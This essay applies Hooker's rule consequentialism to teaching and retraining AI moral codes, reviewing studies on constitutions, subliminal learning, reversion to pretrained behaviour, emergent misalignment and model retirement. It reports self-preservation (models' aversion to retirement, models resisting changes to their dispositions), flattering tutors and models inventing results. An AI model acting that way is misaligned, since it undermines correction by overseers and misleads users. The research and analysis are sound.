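Hooker ranks codes partly by how hard they are to teach, so it would be useful to see several codes taught to the same learner. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small model whose numbers are public. They first trained it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything, and more than 90 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of it on four constitutions, which are written sets of principles:

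- The consequentialist constitution judges conduct by its results. It mentions rule consequentialism as one acceptable version.
- The deontological constitution, which draws on Kant, forbids some acts whatever their results.
- The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and asks the AI to cultivate honesty, justice and self-respect.
- The subordinate constitution is based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave. It tells the AI to take its goals from human beings.

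Each copy learned from 1,000 examples. Half taught it to be helpful, and half showed safe answers revised to fit its constitution. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad version of the training, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the two narrow versions.

All the copies became much safer, even on harms their training had left out. The worst of the narrowly trained copies gave unsafe answers 56 percentage points less often than the original model. But how the constitutions ranked depended on what the training covered. After broad training, the virtue model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe. After training only on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest overall. When Del Pinal and colleagues tested narrowly trained models on misinformation, which they had left out of the training, the consequentialist model did worse than the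 virtue and deontological models.

The models also had to say whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks, such as the claim that some duties hold whatever the consequences. A model could score up to 8 points, depending on how strongly it favoured its own outlook over the others and how it compared with the other models.

| Constitution | Score after broad lessons | Score after narrow lessons |
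|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

A few hundred examples of refusing to help with bullying could also teach a model something about Kant. The low scores for the subordinate constitution are harder to interpret because the broadly trained model hedged so much. It openly disagreed with only 5 per cent of the statements about deferring to authority.

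The virtue scores need care for a different reason. The original model had a head start, because it already tended to agree with virtue ethics before it was taught any ethics. It must have acquired this tendency from its pretraining text or from its training to be helpful.

Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a moral outlook will generalize poorly if it is not robustly represented in what the model learned in pretraining. They did not measure this directly. But if they are right, a code that many people have written in favour of will be easier to teach, whether or not it is a good one. If a company pretrained a model only on newspapers from segregated Mississippi, a segregationist code would probably be easy to teach, and the difficulty of teaching racial equality would partly reflect the editors' beliefs. Hooker invented the new-generation assumption to keep such beliefs out of the comparison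 between moral codes.

### Lessons from older models

Developers have more control over a model's education than any parent has over a child's. They choose the pretraining text, write the constitution and decide which answers to reward. But they do not write most of the lessons themselves. Six different models wrote the 15 million documents that Tice and colleagues used, and a version of Meta's Llama wrote the moral education articles in the study by Maini and colleagues. Model-written text also reaches new models by accident, because the internet now contains so much of it.

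An older model with the wrong dispositions might pass them on through lessons that look good, like the father who reads his daughter a leaflet about equality but gets angry only when she contradicts her brother. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that harmful dispositions could spread in the same way.

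Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences. A model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences about topics such as software updates, and other models checked that the meaning had not changed. A copy of the model trained on these paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was much weaker for some other animals, and not statistically significant for owls.

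Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same model trained on numbers from the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, so after the first step the habit weakened by about a tenth per generation. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that preceded every training question, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the model still showed traces of the preference. Decay might generally be faster, because the researchers picked two of their three starting models for producing a lot of usable data.

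Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's numbers, and usually when they changed the instructions between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a very small model after adjusting all the numbers, so LoRA is not always necessary.

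Tang and colleagues also found that preferences could pass between models that had started from different random numbers and been trained on text in a different order, but much less strongly. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in these ways, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point.

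This suggests that the risk is greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to teach another. Beam's developers did something like this. They trained a safety teacher from their own pretrained model, then had the final model learn from it and from another teacher trained for general ability. Good dispositions can spread this way as well as bad ones, and spreading them was presumably the aim. Nobody has shown that a whole moral code, rather than a simple preference such as a liking for dolphins, can pass unnoticed through unrelated lessons.

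Hooker's teachers have internalized either the ideal code or something else. AI developers can also use a teacher with few moral commitments that faithfully follows whichever constitution it gets, an option human societies lack. Del Pinal and colleagues chose an older model with only light safety training to revise their examples, because they worried that a model with strong values of its own would distort the four constitutions.

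### The closest of the three starting points

Of the three kinds of learner whose costs Hooker might have counted, a new model is most like a child who holds no code but is growing up among adults who do. The comparison fits best at the end of pretraining, before the model is taught a code. By then it has absorbed many moral outlooks from other people, unlike Hooker's imagined child, but it has no firm commitment to any of them, unlike an adult with a rival code.

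The extra work of overcoming moral beliefs in the pretraining text is like the 2 extra units needed to teach Code B to children who saw adults following Code A. For human children, this extra work should shrink as the old generation dies and people who learned the new code take over the teaching. But text outlasts its authors, so a segregationist editorial from 1955 can go into the pretraining text of every new model, even long after everyone who agreed with it has died.

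This makes Hooker's distinction hard to apply to AI, because two of the reasons for it now conflict. One reason to count children's natural partiality, but not taught beliefs, was that only the partiality has to come back in each generation. By that reasoning, developers should count the cost of overcoming old prejudices in the pretraining text, since that cost comes back with every model trained on it. But Hooker's main argument was that unjustified beliefs should have no influence on which code is best, which implies that developers should leave that cost out.

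A developer could reduce the cost by rewriting the text once and reusing it, as Maini and colleagues did with the postcard page. If rewriting cost 6 units and saved 2 for each new model, the savings would equal the cost by the third model. Rewriting would then be a one-time cost, more like that of converting a society's adults.

Hooker's main argument requires leaving the cost out altogether. To do that, he would have to imagine, for each code, a model pretrained on the writings of people who had lived by that code for generations. The stories of well-behaved AIs are a small part of one such body of writing, though the models that wrote them learned to write from existing text.

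## Retraining a deployed AI model and whether the cost should count

Changing the moral code of a model already in use is similar to changing the minds of adults. The model has settled dispositions, and many people may rely on them. Retraining, or further training meant to change those dispositions, is therefore the closest counterpart in AI to getting a society to give up its moral beliefs. Its cost depends partly on how firmly models hold what they have learned.

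### How firmly models hold their dispositions

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They saved copies of pretrained models during post-training, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones was easier in all 27 comparisons, with training error between 0.1 and 42 per cent higher in the other direction.

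They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples lost the effects of that training fastest at first. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues' explanation is that further training erases what a model learned from a small body of text faster than what it learned from a large one. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the post-training text, the model should lose its fit to the post-training text roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The proof relies on idealized assumptions about the text, and the largest models in the experiments had only 13 billion parameters.

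Bad dispositions can disappear just as quickly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on harmful answers until the models misbehaved on many unrelated subjects. A few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the misbehaviour. They also found that models that had learned to give safe answers in one fixed form lost their safety faster than models that had learned from varied answers.

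However, earlier training can leave traces that don't show in a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the models behaved roughly as they had at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. A model that has apparently lost an unwanted behaviour may therefore need very little training to regain it. Huang and colleagues tested only training by imitation, on limited data, and say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

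Vo and colleagues found a similar gap in models that preferred owls. By the tenth generation, the internal signal of the preference was still at more than half the first teacher's level, but the models' owl-favoring behavior had weakened much more.

A model's values sometimes seem hard to change only because the training data contains little that would change them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions about topics such as immigration during post-training. When a small Llama model learned to imitate real conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the models' values much less, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers made the values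 in each pair differ, this training could change the models' values too.

The method of retraining also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven copies of a Llama model, which ranged from never siding with the Democrats to doing so 99 per cent of the time. Then they retrained each copy:

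- Imitating a roughly even mixture of both parties' answers made every copy roughly neutral.
- An even mixture of marked pairs left the copies close to where they had started. The most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.
- Some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not make certain copies neutral with any mixture.

Two copies with the same leaning could also differ in how easily their answers could be changed. One intervention during use changed 2 per cent of the answers from copies that had leaned Republican from the start, and 10 per cent of those from copies that had begun neutral and become Republican later.

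Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that it mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports a version of this hypothesis, reporting that programs of a few kilobytes were enough to make pretrained models good at mathematics, translation and following instructions. But these are abilities, and the finding might not apply to a model's values. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changed how models used information about a text more than it changed whether they had that information, though in some models it changed both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that post-training affects only style.

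### Side effects

Retraining can change dispositions that nobody meant to change. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 invented texts about compassion for animals and scored 60 per cent on a test of moral concern for animals. After further training on 5,000 examples of helpful answers to general requests, it scored 36 per cent. When the further training used 5,000 programming examples instead, it scored 65 per cent, not a statistically significant change. In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning, the scores were 15 per cent after helpfulness training and 30 per cent after programming training.

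The helpfulness examples also lowered the model's score on a more general test of moral reasoning in English, from 58 to 46 per cent, while the programming examples raised it to 72 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of training disappeared when the test included Malay and Hindi. All these results come from one small model, with another model as the judge, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

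Training a model on a narrow task sometimes has much broader effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Dickson trained nine models on insecure computer code. Afterwards, 0.68 per cent of their answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.07 per cent before. The rate rose about tenfold but was still low. However, other studies found that bad medical advice was among the most harmful kinds of narrow training data.

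Retraining can also make a model lose abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. In another study, the versions of a reasoning model that became safest also lost the most in general ability. The survey defines this "safety tax" as inevitable, which seems too strong, because Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on four standard tests after the first stage of their training. A developer has to test for such losses in each case.

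### Going back to an earlier copy

Developers can restore a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted code and teach it the new code from there, which societies can't do with adults. Suppose retraining the current model costs *R*, restoring the earlier copy costs *B*, and teaching that copy the new code costs *T*. Changing the model then costs at most the smaller of *R* and *B* + *T*. If *R* is 20, *B* is 1 and *T* is 8, the developer can restore and teach the earlier copy for 9. However hard the current model is to retrain, changing it costs little more than teaching a new one, unless restoring the earlier copy would lose other useful things the model has learned since.

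Replacing a moral code that a person already holds is usually harder than teaching one to a child, but the reverse can be true of models. Earlier lessons can speed up later ones, so a model that once held the new code and lost it may cost less to retrain than a fresh copy would cost to teach.

### The costs of replacing a model in use

The largest costs of changing a model may fall on the people who use it. A developer deciding whether to retrain or replace one should consider at least four kinds of cost:

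- the computing needed to retrain it or to train a successor;
- testing, by the developer and by every business that has built something on the model;
- disruption to people who rely on how it behaves;
- harm to the model itself, if it has interests.

Retraining can take little computing, since a few thousand examples are almost nothing compared with the text used in pretraining. Testing is harder to cut back because the side effects of retraining are hard to predict. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching.

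A new model may be better at nearly everything and still break a product that was adjusted to the old model's behavior. On OpenAI's community forum, one developer worried that losing an image model would spoil a game's visual identity. Another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a genuine "behavioral replacement".

The last kind of cost is the most uncertain. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists as its most speculative concern that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences related to being replaced. A model might also act to preserve its present dispositions, which would make changing it riskier.

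Fiora Starlight (2026), writing on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, says in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement, and that newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Training may instead have changed only what they say about retirement, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either kind of answer.

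### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how attached people can become to a model. The company first withdrew it around the release of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

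The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter asked OpenAI to publish the finished model without its training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a dish without asking for the recipe.

As of December 2026, software developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI will shut them down on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice on October 14, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Someone complained in the title of a thread on the forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

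Anthropic has tried to make retirement less final. It promises to preserve every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its website and to developers on request. After the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

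Anthropic doesn't promise to keep every model available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists sixteen active models and two awaiting retirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, and Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on January 22. Anthropic still commits to preserving its models and hopes to make past ones publicly available again.

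In both cases, it was users who had to adjust. In Hooker's example of religious toleration, the change is difficult mainly for those who have to give up the old code.

### Choosing a code for future models

Suppose a company runs a tutoring model that praises every essay, however bad. The company is deciding whether its models should flatter students or give them candid criticism. Should it count the cost of changing the model it has now?

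Hooker's argument about unjustified beliefs suggests that the cost of retraining a deployed model should not count. The present model flatters because last year's training happened to reward praise. If the cost of undoing that training counted, the difficulty of removing flattery would be a reason to keep it, as it would be for sexism in Hooker's example. Students who had never met the model would gain nothing from keeping the flattery.

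The experiments strengthen the argument in one respect. Liu and colleagues easily removed a preference with one training method but barely shifted it with another. If displacement costs counted, whether a model ought to flatter students could depend on which training method its developer used, which is even odder than having it depend on how stubborn the neighbours are.

The company might reply that it is choosing a product and has no interest in moral theory. But it could train its next model from a pretrained copy that has never learned to flatter. The cost of teaching that model would then not include the cost of changing the present one.

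Users are a harder problem because the next model will have the same ones. OpenAI says that complaints about losing GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so people's attachment to an old model did affect its successors. To decide whether it should have, we could extend Hooker's assumption from the learner to the users and ask whether people who had never used a model would be better off with a warm one. If they would, warmth belongs in the code on its own merits. If people want warmth only because they are used to it, their attachment is a reason to give them time to adjust.

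This will not settle every case, because some habits are like Levy's keyboard layout, and a good code could include a rule against changing them abruptly. Such a rule would protect the students' expectation that the tutor will answer in a familiar format, but it would not make empty praise good teaching.

Hooker's argument for a single code carries over less easily to AI models because they have different jobs. A model playing a character in a game may flatter the king, for example. But if displacement costs counted, a tutor model that was hard to retrain might be right to flatter students while a new one would be wrong to, so the standard for a student's feedback would depend on which model answered. This resembles the difference between the restaurant owners in Michigan and Mississippi. To decide which differences to allow, we can use the same test as for people and ask whether the difference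 would still be useful if every model had the code. Games would still need flatterers, but nobody would need an exception for badly trained tutors.

### Deciding whether to retrain

Once the company has chosen a code, it still has to decide what to do with its present model, and the cost of changing that model clearly counts in this decision. Suppose candid tutoring does 12 units of good a month and flattering tutoring does 10. Teaching either code to a new model costs 4 units, and a new model will stay in use for twelve months. The company will retire its present model in five months anyway. Retraining it now would cost 1 unit in computing, 5 in testing and 7 in disruption. Replacing it early with a candid model from another company would cost 18.

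| Decision | Option | Good done | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the next model | Flattering | 120 | 4 | 116 |
| | Candid | 144 | 4 | 140 |
| Present model, for five months | Leave it as it is | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| | Retrain it to be candid | 60 | 13 | 47 |
| | Replace it early | 60 | 18 | 42 |

The company should choose the candid code and leave its present model as it is. If it preferred the flattering code because that code leads 50 to 47, it would train the next model to flatter too and lose 24 units over the year.

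Retraining gains 2 units of good a month and costs 13, so it would be worthwhile if the present model had more than six and a half months left. It would also be worthwhile now if flattery did more damage. If students who got only praise kept failing their exams, and the flattering tutor did only 6 units of good a month, leaving it alone would be worth 30 units and retraining it would still be worth 47.

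Even if the company doesn't retrain the model, the flattery is still unacceptable. The company can warn students that the praise is generous, much as the schoolteacher in Mississippi could think segregation was wrong while working against it slowly.

The company should consider any interests the model has when making this second decision. If retraining would frustrate a preference that matters morally, the company should add that to the 13 units. But the preference should not affect which code is best, especially since the company's own training may have produced it. Otherwise, a developer could justify almost any code by training a model to dread losing it.

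### Where the parallel fails

The children in Hooker's theory grow up together as a generation, whereas a developer trains one model and runs many copies of it. The copies may behave differently in different conversations, but they have all had the same moral training.

This greatly reduces the importance of teaching costs. If a complicated rule costs 1 unit to teach to each child, teaching a million children costs a million units. If teaching it to a model that serves a million people costs 1,000 units, the cost is a thousandth of a unit per person. The best code for a model could therefore be much longer and more demanding than the best code for humans. There would still be some reason to keep it simple, because people would need to understand it well enough to know what to expect.

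Developers can also alter the learner itself. Hooker sets genetic changes aside, but each new AI model may have a different design and different pretraining text, so developers have no fixed kind of learner for measuring teaching costs. They can even build a learner to suit the code they prefer. Unless we specify a model or method, it is therefore unclear what it means for one code to be harder to teach than another. This is a serious problem for using Hooker's whole formula to rank codes for AI. It is less of a problem for the argument that displacement costs should be left out, since a code deserves no credit for suiting a model that the developer is about to retire.

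Old and new models also run side by side. A code that works well when every model follows it might require a model to trust reports from other models. If some older models invent their results, the new model will pass on false information. This is the ideal-world objection again, so a developer must consider how a new model will behave among models with other codes. A general rule to check doubtful reports would help, even among new models, since they also make mistakes.

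Developers regularly decide when to retire a model, whereas the people of the schoolteacher's town could not decide when the last segregationist would stop teaching. Developers are therefore partly responsible for how long models with different moral codes have to work together.
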